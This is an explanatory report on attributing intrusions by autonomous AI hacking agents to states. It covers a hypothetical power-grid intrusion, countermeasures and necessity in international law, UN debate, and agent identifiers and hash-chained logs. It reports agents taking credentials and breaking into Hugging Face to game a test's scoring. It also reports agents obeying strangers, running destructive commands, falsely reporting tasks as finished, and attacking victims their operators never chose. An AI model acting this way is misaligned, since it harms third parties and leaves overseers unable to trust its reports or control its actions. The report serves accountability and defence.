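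The Kremlin denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian companies were among the victims. This was weak evidence of innocence because the malware spread by itself. The same defence would be weak if an AI agent picked its own targets, as the Zhuhai hacker's agent did when it targeted machines in his own country.

### An agent in the power grid

In February 2024, US agencies wrote that Volt Typhoon's choice of targets and behaviour were "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage". They concluded with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt American infrastructure. That inference would be less reliable if an AI agent had chosen the targets.

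Suppose States A and B are in a tense border dispute, and A's intelligence service tells an agent to estimate B's steel production. The agent works out that electricity use is a good guide to output, so it enters the grid operator's network and copies the steelworks' meter records. It picks up a password that would also let it switch off substations, and nobody in A has read the agent's log of these actions.

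B's engineers find the intruder that night. The access would be equally useful for spying and sabotage, so B's ministers may take it as a threat to cut the power unless they give way at the border. A's leaders did not mean to threaten anyone and do not know there is anything to explain. B could wrongly take their silence as a sign that A is preparing a surprise attack, and A could then see B's military alert as unprovoked.

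B should look at what the agent did inside the network. Copying meter records for steelworks fits economic spying, while repeatedly testing the switching controls would be much more worrying. The stolen password is ambiguous evidence, since agents may collect credentials just in case they are useful. OpenAI's agents took many credentials at Hugging Face while mainly trying to learn how a test was scored.

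### What A could say

| A's reply | What it concedes in law | What would make it believable |
|---|---|---|
| "Not ours" | Nothing | Help with B's investigation, and evidence pointing to another operator |
| "Ours, but not ordered" | That the intrusion was A's act, if a state body ran the agent in its official work | The original instructions, and action against whoever exceeded them |
| "A malfunction" | The same, and that A's controls failed | Logs that match B's own records, and the suspension of similar agents |

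State A's safest legal reply to state B's accusation is to deny that the agent is its own, though A may still have to act against an agent on its territory. But A's foreign minister may never have heard of the agent, and so could sincerely deny it and be wrong. If the intrusion stopped an hour after B complained, B would have good reason to doubt the denial. A minister who does not yet know whether the agent is A's would do better to promise an answer by a fixed time.

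If A says the agent was "ours, but not ordered", it admits the fact that is usually hardest for B to prove, which is that the agent was A's. If A's own intelligence service ran the agent, the operation is attributable to A even without an order, though A can still argue that it never meant to coerce B and that copying meter records was ordinary espionage. If private volunteers ran the agent, A should be careful about saying "ours", because adopting their operation would make it A's own act, while expressing regret would not.

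If A replies that the agent malfunctioned, it is also mainly making a claim about its motive, since force majeure would rarely excuse it. The reply could even alarm B, which might reasonably ask how many other agents A cannot control.

India gave this explanation in March 2022, two days after one of its missiles landed in Pakistan. It expressed regret, blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance and ordered an inquiry. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate. In August India dismissed three officers for departing from procedure, so human error was also a cause. The missile had no warhead and India gained nothing from firing it, which made an accident easier to believe. Access to a rival's power grid is valuable, so A would have to offer more than India did to be believed.

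A's most convincing step would be to give B the agent's instructions and a list of every system the agent had entered and the passwords it had taken. B could compare these with its own logs and change the passwords. The disclosure would be more credible because it would harm A by revealing A's methods, but A's intelligence service would probably resist it.

### China's reply to Anthropic

China used none of these explanations when Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of the espionage campaign it called GTG-1002. Asked about it, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the specifics. He called such accusations groundless and without evidence, said that China opposes hacking and fights it under the law, and rejected "smears under the pretext of cybersecurity" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular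 Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025).

The complaint about evidence has some merit when it comes to who the hackers were, since Anthropic published much less about that than about what they did. Anthropic expressed high confidence that the group was state-sponsored, but The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) notes that the company did not disclose how it had identified the hackers or name the roughly 30 targets.

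Lin's answer is also poor evidence that China was not involved, because the ministry would probably have said much the same whether or not the state had sponsored the group. It gave similar answers to the American accusations of March 2025 and September 2026. Lin did not suggest that the software had chosen the victims, an excuse that would have been unconvincing because, by Anthropic's account, people entered the targets.

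### Retaliation and necessity

If A broke international law, B may take countermeasures, such as disabling the servers that A's intelligence service uses for spying. Countermeasures must be proportionate, involve no force, and aim to make A stop or repair the harm. B must normally ask A to comply first, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

B bears the risk of a wrong attribution because a countermeasure is lawful only if its target has already broken the law. If the agent belonged to State C, B has disabled an innocent state's servers, and an honest mistake does not excuse it. A government that is 90 percent sure of its attribution accepts a one in ten chance of committing a wrongful act itself.

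A mistake about purpose can be just as serious. Suppose B correctly identifies A but justifies its response by the rule against coercive intervention. If nobody in A meant to coerce B, that justification fails, and B must show that the intrusion broke another rule, such as respect for B's sovereignty. Expelling A's diplomats would be safer, because that is lawful even if A has done nothing wrong.

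Suppose the agent is running on rented servers in neutral State D and is about to cut power to B's hospitals. B could instead plead necessity under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility and disable those servers, if this were the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. B must not seriously damage an essential interest of D, and it must not have contributed to the danger.

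B does not have to know who launched the agent, or why, to plead necessity, because the plea depends on the danger and not on anyone's wrongdoing. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker leaking oil off Cornwall, after other attempts to limit the spill had failed. The International Law Commission cites this as an example of necessity, although the ship's owners had not attacked Britain.

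The conditions for this plea are strict. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea that environmental dangers justified abandoning a dam project on the Danube. It found that the dangers were too uncertain and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them. B would not meet the conditions if the agent had only copied meter records, and B could often disconnect the affected system or ask D to shut down the servers. Even if the plea succeeded, B might still owe compensation.

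### How a mistake could escalate

Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* summarises a 2026 study of highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which could independently run campaigns that now take tens of experienced hackers several months. Cyber operations have rarely caused serious escalation, partly because people could pause, redirect or abort them. The researchers worry about accidental escalation, because agents would make attacks on military systems more frequent and would fail in ways that states understand less well. They do not expect agents to make states more willing to start a war deliberately.

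The researchers expect governments to have time to calm a crisis after an attack on banks or other civilian systems. They worry most about conventional military networks that share equipment with nuclear command systems. A state that found an intruder there might fear that a first strike was coming and have only minutes to decide what to do. No government treated NotPetya as grounds for war, but they all had more than minutes to decide.

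The study is less helpful on power grids. The researchers reason that a state prepared to damage a rival's infrastructure is probably already prepared for conventional war. This assumes that officials chose the grid. If B followed the same reasoning after finding A's agent, it could conclude that A was ready to fight even though A's leaders did not know about the intrusion.

A hotline would help only if the person answering could quickly find out what A's agents were doing. Its usefulness would also depend on political relations. The United States and Russia extended a crisis line to cyber incidents in 2013, but in 2024 the Kremlin indicated that the line was not in use.

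Just Security reports proposals for states to promise not to use such agents against nuclear command systems, and to have senior officials approve high-risk operations based on written risk assessments. Such records would also let A's leaders check whether an agent was theirs before they denied it.

### What governments have said at the UN

The UN's Global Mechanism on information security held its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July 2026, the week after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. The permanent body replaces two decades of temporary groups, as EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains.

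Delegations mostly discussed AI as something that hostile people use. The Netherlands said the rise of agentic AI was speeding up existing threats, and Greece warned about the misuse of autonomous cyber tools. Australia mentioned target selection, but meant AI that helps people plan physical strikes. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, the wider debate treated AI as a "force multiplier". None of these descriptions covers an agent that attacks someone its operator never wanted to harm. New Zealand asked the mechanism to leave general AI governance to other UN bodies and concentrate on what AI means for cybersecurity.

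States were far apart on accusations. The United States promised to identify states and other attackers and make countries that use cyber operations to hurt others "pay a heavy price". Iran listed "fabricated attribution" among the threats it wanted the mechanism to discuss. Russia complained that its accusers had supplied no evidence, in public or in private, and had not used the UN's directory of national contacts. In the power grid case, B could use the directory to ask A about the intrusion before accusing it.

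A binding agreement looks unlikely soon. According to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), Russia pressed for one, but the United States called it impossible as long as some members were attacking others.

Other UN discussions have come closer to addressing unintended attacks. In September, a UN scientific panel assessed the Hugging Face intrusion and warned that a local failure of AI agents could spread across national borders, according to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). Two days later, at a high-level Security Council meeting, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting system. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman asked for secure channels for governments and technical experts to share emerging threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for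 stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

The mechanism's thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December (Global Partners Digital, 2026). One of them will cover emerging threats and new technology affecting critical infrastructure, so governments could use it to discuss what a state should do when its own AI agent is found in another country's power grid.

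## Agent identifiers and logs: what they would prove

When a government finds another state's agent in its power grid, it needs to know who runs the agent and what that operator told it to do. An agent identifier, a credential or record that links a running agent to its operator, its developer or both, could show who runs it. A log of the agent's instructions and actions could help show what the operator told it to do, though identifiers and logs both work best when operators cooperate.

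### How an identifier would work

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, would give an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. A model's name would not identify a particular agent, because thousands of people may be running agents on the same model. The paper compares the ID to the tail number that distinguishes one Boeing 747 from another. Each ID contains a unique string and can also link to safety documents, past incidents and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

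South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, worked out how an agent could prove that a particular person had authorised it. Their scheme extends OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another, or let an app read their calendar. Suppose a sales manager wants an agent to check prices on a wholesaler's website:

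1. The manager logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms who holds an account. The provider issues a signed token about the manager.
2. The manager registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of what it can do.
3. The manager signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and can state what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
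4. The agent presents its credentials to the wholesaler's website. The site checks the signatures, the expiry date and whether the permission covers the request.
5. If the agent causes harm, the wholesaler gives its identifier to whoever holds the manager's name and asks them to disclose it.

For the last step, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the operator's identity so that websites never see it. Internet providers already play a similar role when they give a customer's details to the police. The paper leaves open who could ask the intermediary for a name and on what grounds. A victim who needed a court order might wait weeks for the name, but if a simple form were enough, a company could use it to unmask a critic.

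The website must also verify that an ID belongs to the agent presenting it. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, invent one in someone else's name or attach a real one to a different agent. Encryption protects against alteration, and digital signatures expose invented IDs. The agent can stop an attacker from reusing a real ID by signing each request with a private key that only its software holds.

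Suppose the manager's agent guesses a password and copies a private price list. The tokens would show whose account the agent came from and what the manager had formally permitted. If the permission covered only public pages, it would support the manager's claim that the break-in was unintended, but it would not prove it, because a dishonest manager could sign a narrow permission and then type a different instruction.

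### Standards and protocols so far

*AI Identity*, a survey published in April 2026, found no technical standard that covers a delegation from start to finish, and no US federal law on AI identity. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 with identity, authorisation and security as its priorities.

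The most detailed work is at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who work for companies including Amazon, OpenAI and Okta, combine existing standards instead of inventing a new protocol. They give each agent one identifier and a short-lived credential. They reject permanent API keys because anyone who copies one can use it. They also keep credentials away from the language model, so that hidden instructions on a web page cannot make the model disclose them. An IETF working group adopted their draft and replaced it with its own version in September.

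The draft creates no legal duty. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its "mission" but do not specify how software should translate a mission into permissions, which is the step that matters most for intent. A credential could therefore show that an agent was allowed to use a network scanner without showing whether its operator wanted it to check the company's own servers or find servers belonging to others.

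*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) deals with agents that delegate work to other agents. A website would have to check every link in the chain of delegation, and no agent could pass on more permission than it had. These rules would help if an agent started its own assistants, but they would have done little at Hugging Face, where many agents joined the attack through an improvised message board and nobody had authorised any of them to be there.

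Companies have also published protocols. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools, originally offered communication and optional access controls but no broader identity system, as South and colleagues noted in January 2025. Later versions added authorisation through OAuth. Google's Agent Payments Protocol comes closer to recording a mandate, because a shopper can sign a statement of what the agent may buy. Such a statement would be good evidence of what an honest operator asked for, but a hacker has no reason to sign one.

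### Attacks in which nobody checks a credential

An identifier helps when an agent requests access, but not when it gets in through a security flaw. In the Zhuhai case, the agent looked for n8n servers with a flaw that would let it in without a credential.

An operator can also refuse to register an agent. BOSSAI's operator had altered models running on his own hardware, so he did not need any company to issue him an ID. Chan and colleagues say they have not worked out how IDs would apply to agents that people run themselves. They suggest that important services could require an ID or restrict agents without one. In their example, an agent creates several others to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records their IDs, which lead the police back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might also find the user through internet addresses, but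 more slowly.

For intrusions, it would make more sense for the attacker's suppliers to require agent IDs than to expect victims to check them. The Zhuhai hacker used Telegram and DeepSeek's servers, and his agent searched GitHub for attack code. Any of these services could ask for a credential. But they would have trouble telling an agent from an ordinary program, because an agent can write a program to make its requests. An agent's operator may also prefer not to label it, as Perplexity did when Amazon wanted to recognise Perplexity's shopping agent.

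The Hugging Face attack is a better test, because OpenAI was not trying to hide. Chocron and colleagues point out that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic. A mark on all traffic leaving OpenAI's test systems might have saved several days. But the agents also attacked from an outside machine, whose traffic would not have carried the mark.

Better credentials might have done more to prevent that attack than to trace it. The agents used credentials that someone had exposed on the internet. If those credentials had expired quickly, or had required a private key that wasn't exposed with them, the agents might have been unable to use them.

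### An agent that obeys strangers

Even a valid identifier may lead to someone who did not give the order. Shapira and colleagues set up six agents using OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and gave them email and chat accounts. Each agent had an owner who controlled its settings. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive commands on their own systems. They were also vulnerable to people who impersonated an owner.

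Suppose a stranger tells the manager's agent to break into the wholesaler's system, and it obeys. The agent's credentials are genuine and lead to the manager. A log that follows the IETF draft would list the manager as the person the agent was acting for. An investigator could easily charge the wrong person unless the log also recorded who sent each message and how the agent's software confirmed the sender's identity.

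The agents in the study could also edit the files containing their own instructions. An investigator who finds a hostile instruction in such a file needs dated copies of the file to tell whether the owner wrote it. An agent's own report would not settle who wrote it, because in several cases agents reported finishing tasks that the state of the system showed were unfinished.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, so their study shows that strangers can take over an agent in this way but not how often it happens. Some attempts failed, including one where an agent refused to help forge an email. An operator who blames a stranger should still have to point to some sign of one, such as a message from an unfamiliar account.

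### A record of who chose the victim

To show who chose the victim, a log would need to record the mandate, the permissions, the candidates the agent considered, the moment of selection and any human approvals. It would also help to know when a person read the log. The table uses what Unit 42 recovered to fill in such a record for the Zhuhai session of 7 May 2026.

| Field | Entry for the Zhuhai session | Legal question it helps to answer |
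|---|---|---|
| Operator | A hacker using the names knaithe and KnYuan | Whose conduct was this, and did that person act for a state? |
| Mandate | A task sent through Telegram; whether it mentioned China is unclear | Did the operator intend unauthorised access? Did a state order the operation? |
| Permissions | A search procedure and attack skills that the hacker had added | What could the operator expect the agent to do? |
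| Candidates considered | 84 Langflow installations, then ten families of software, then 25,209 n8n installations in China | Was a victim of this kind foreseeable? In wartime, could someone have checked the target? |
| Selection | About 100 n8n addresses sampled and three vulnerable machines attacked | Did a person or the agent pick this victim, and for what stated reason? |
| Human approvals | None recovered after the opening task | Did anyone know about this victim and agree to the attack? |
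| Log first read by a person | Unknown | Did the operator learn of the attack and let it continue? |

This record is unusually full, but its biggest gap is in the mandate, which does not show whether the hacker chose the country. It matters when the log was read, because an order to continue given after reading it counts as a new act.

Current standards would leave out parts of this record. The IETF draft requires a log to include the agent's identifier, the user, the resource or tool, the action, the authorisation decision and the time, along with any risk assessment or withdrawal of permission. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) observes that this list omits the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore show that an agent used its scanner but not which address it scanned. The list also omits the candidates an agent rejected,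 which help to show what it was looking for.

Approvals need particular care. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a company claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent sends a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window. But company policy requires an approval on a separate authorisation server, naming the recipient and the exact attachment, and the server has no such approval. The click shows only that the chat program recorded a confirmation under that person's account.

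A proper approval would be stronger evidence because the agent could not have written it, but Zhao accepts that it would not show what the approver understood. Someone who approved an attack on "server 17" may not have known that the server belonged to a hospital, so the approval record should also include what the screen displayed at the time.

### Making a log hard to alter

The first precaution is to keep the log where the agent cannot reach it. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level control of an internal software store, so they might have been able to alter a log kept there. A separate program should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change or delete it.

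The program can also sign each entry with a private key. The signature shows that whoever held the key signed the entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entry is true.

A hash chain protects the order of the log entries. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and in a chain each new code depends on the entry and the previous code. In this toy version, a number represents each entry. The program starts with a code of 10. For each entry, it multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the entry's number and keeps the last two digits.

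| Entry | Its number | Code | Code if someone changes entry 2 to 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 84 | 84 |
| 2 | 27 | 15 | 40 |
| 3 | 31 | 36 | 11 |

Changing the second entry also changes every later code. A real system uses a function such as SHA-256, which makes it impractical to find a different entry that gives the same code. *aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes computing each row's code from the previous code, the row's number and the row's contents.

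Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate all the codes after it. The operator can make such changes detectable by regularly sending the latest code to an outside party. If that party has 36 and the log now ends in 11, somebody has altered the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that a tamper-evident log kept by the operator still requires others to trust the operator. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces this well-established technique from early work on digital timestamps to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

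A hash chain cannot expose an entry that was false or missing from the start. If the program had never recorded entry 2, the toy log would end in 19, the outside party would have received 19, and every check would succeed.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a real agent program omit a model's reply from its log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The log's hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs. Ordinary faults can also make records incomplete. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, saved records that lacked some of the model's actions in 19 of 28 unmodified runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

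The proposed solution is a second log, kept outside the agent's software, that records what passes between that software and the model. Comparing the two logs for one set of runs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Human readers who had only the agent's log did much worse on a separate set of records. By majority vote, they identified 37 percent of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10 percent of the unaltered ones.

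The model provider's stored copies matched the second log exactly, so investigators could use a provider's records in place of that log. But an operator who runs the model privately controls both the agent's records and the model's. Dai and colleagues tested only runs of seven minutes or less, with one alteration in each record, so the method might not work as well on a campaign of several weeks.

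### Proving that no person chose

It is easier to prove that a person chose the victim than that nobody did. One genuine instruction naming the victim is enough to show a human choice, but to rule out such an instruction, an investigator needs a complete record of every channel through which someone could have given it.

Zhao proves a general version of this for claims that an agent always followed a rule. If the agent broke the rule once and left no trace, its records would be the same as if it had always followed the rule. Someone who sees only those records cannot tell which happened, so no reliable method can confirm the claim from them, though a single authenticated violation can disprove it.

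The conclusion that no human chose the victim is much better supported for the Hugging Face attack than for the Zhuhai session, because investigators had far more of the records and OpenAI had no evident reason to attack Hugging Face.

In a criminal trial, the prosecutor has to prove intent, so missing records usually help the defendant. They are a bigger problem for a government trying to convince a rival that it did not order an intrusion, because the rival does not have to presume it innocent.

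### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act contains logging rules, but they do not apply yet. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The Article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who checked the result. It does not expressly require a record of an operator's instructions or an agent's reasons for choosing a target.

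Two other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the rule for providers, the organisations that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must keep any logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets a similar minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

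These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The first group had been due to comply on 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the date, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. In September, an international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage, and a European one was awaiting approval. *AUDITA* (2026) mentions an IETF draft for hash-chained agent records that its authors mapped to Article 12.

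Few of the known attacks would have fallen under these rules. Being dangerous does not by itself put a hacking agent on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not cover an intelligence service's agent. It also generally excludes research and testing done before a system goes on the market, which would probably have included OpenAI's test.

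Older laws can still preserve useful records. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets the government require certain communications and computing providers to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while it seeks a court order. US health-privacy rules require hospitals to log activity in systems that hold electronic patient information, so if a hospital is the victim, investigators could compare its log with the agent's.

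China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. This requirement probably covers DeepSeek's servers, but a network log may show only that the hacker connected, not what he asked for. The minimum period for the 7 May session ended in early November.

Malik and colleagues propose a separate rule for a state's own agents. Officials who authorise an autonomous system for offensive operations that could affect civilian infrastructure would have to notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours. The notice would describe the intended range of targets and the foreseeable side effects. But they found that at most one of the six national oversight systems they studied could lawfully receive such a notice today.

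### Objections and replies

Privacy is a serious objection to identifiers, because an ID that an agent shows to many websites could let them track its user. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could also endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. Agents could reveal only what a site needs to know while an intermediary holds the operator's name. That would limit what websites learn, but a government could still force the intermediary to identify someone it wanted to punish.

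Logs may contain private messages, medical information or data that an agent has stolen. The *aiAuthZ* system can erase the contents of old entries without breaking the hash chain, because the chain covers a code for the contents, not the encrypted text. This protects people's data, but erasing the text of a mandate destroys the best evidence of what the operator wanted. A reasonable compromise would be to erase routine sessions on a schedule and preserve those connected to a reported attack.

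Someone who steals a credential can make its owner look responsible for an attack. Credentials that expire quickly reduce the danger, and Chan and colleagues say that investigators should not rely on an ID alone. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that ordinary keys do not prove the operator's physical identity or what code the agent runs, and proposes adding biometric checks and cryptographic proof that a particular program ran. This would make impersonation harder, but a face scan at launch would identify only the person who started the agent, and a stranger might still give it orders later.

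Identifiers need less money and human attention than approvals and logs do. Let's Encrypt already issues website certificates automatically for free, and Chan and colleagues suggest a similar service for people who run their own agents. Approvals need human attention, and South and colleagues warn that people who receive too many permission requests start approving them without reading. Zhao would let a person approve a clearly defined batch of actions, though that person could easily miss a hospital in a batch of 1,000 addresses. Reading logs can also be expensive, and METR's computing for the Hugging Face investigation cost roughly $300 per transcript.

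If websites accepted IDs from only a few companies, those companies could decide who may run an agent. People who run their own models might have to use a large provider. South and colleagues describe an alternative in which many organisations issue credentials that websites can check without a central provider, although this would take more work to build.

More issuers would also make it easier for a careless one to attract dishonest customers. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were less trustworthy than sites without it. In their earlier paper, they recommended limited experiments, with ID requirements focused on services such as large payments and contact with people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, possibly with tighter limits. This would reduce the issuers' power but leave many agents without an identifier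 for an investigator to follow.
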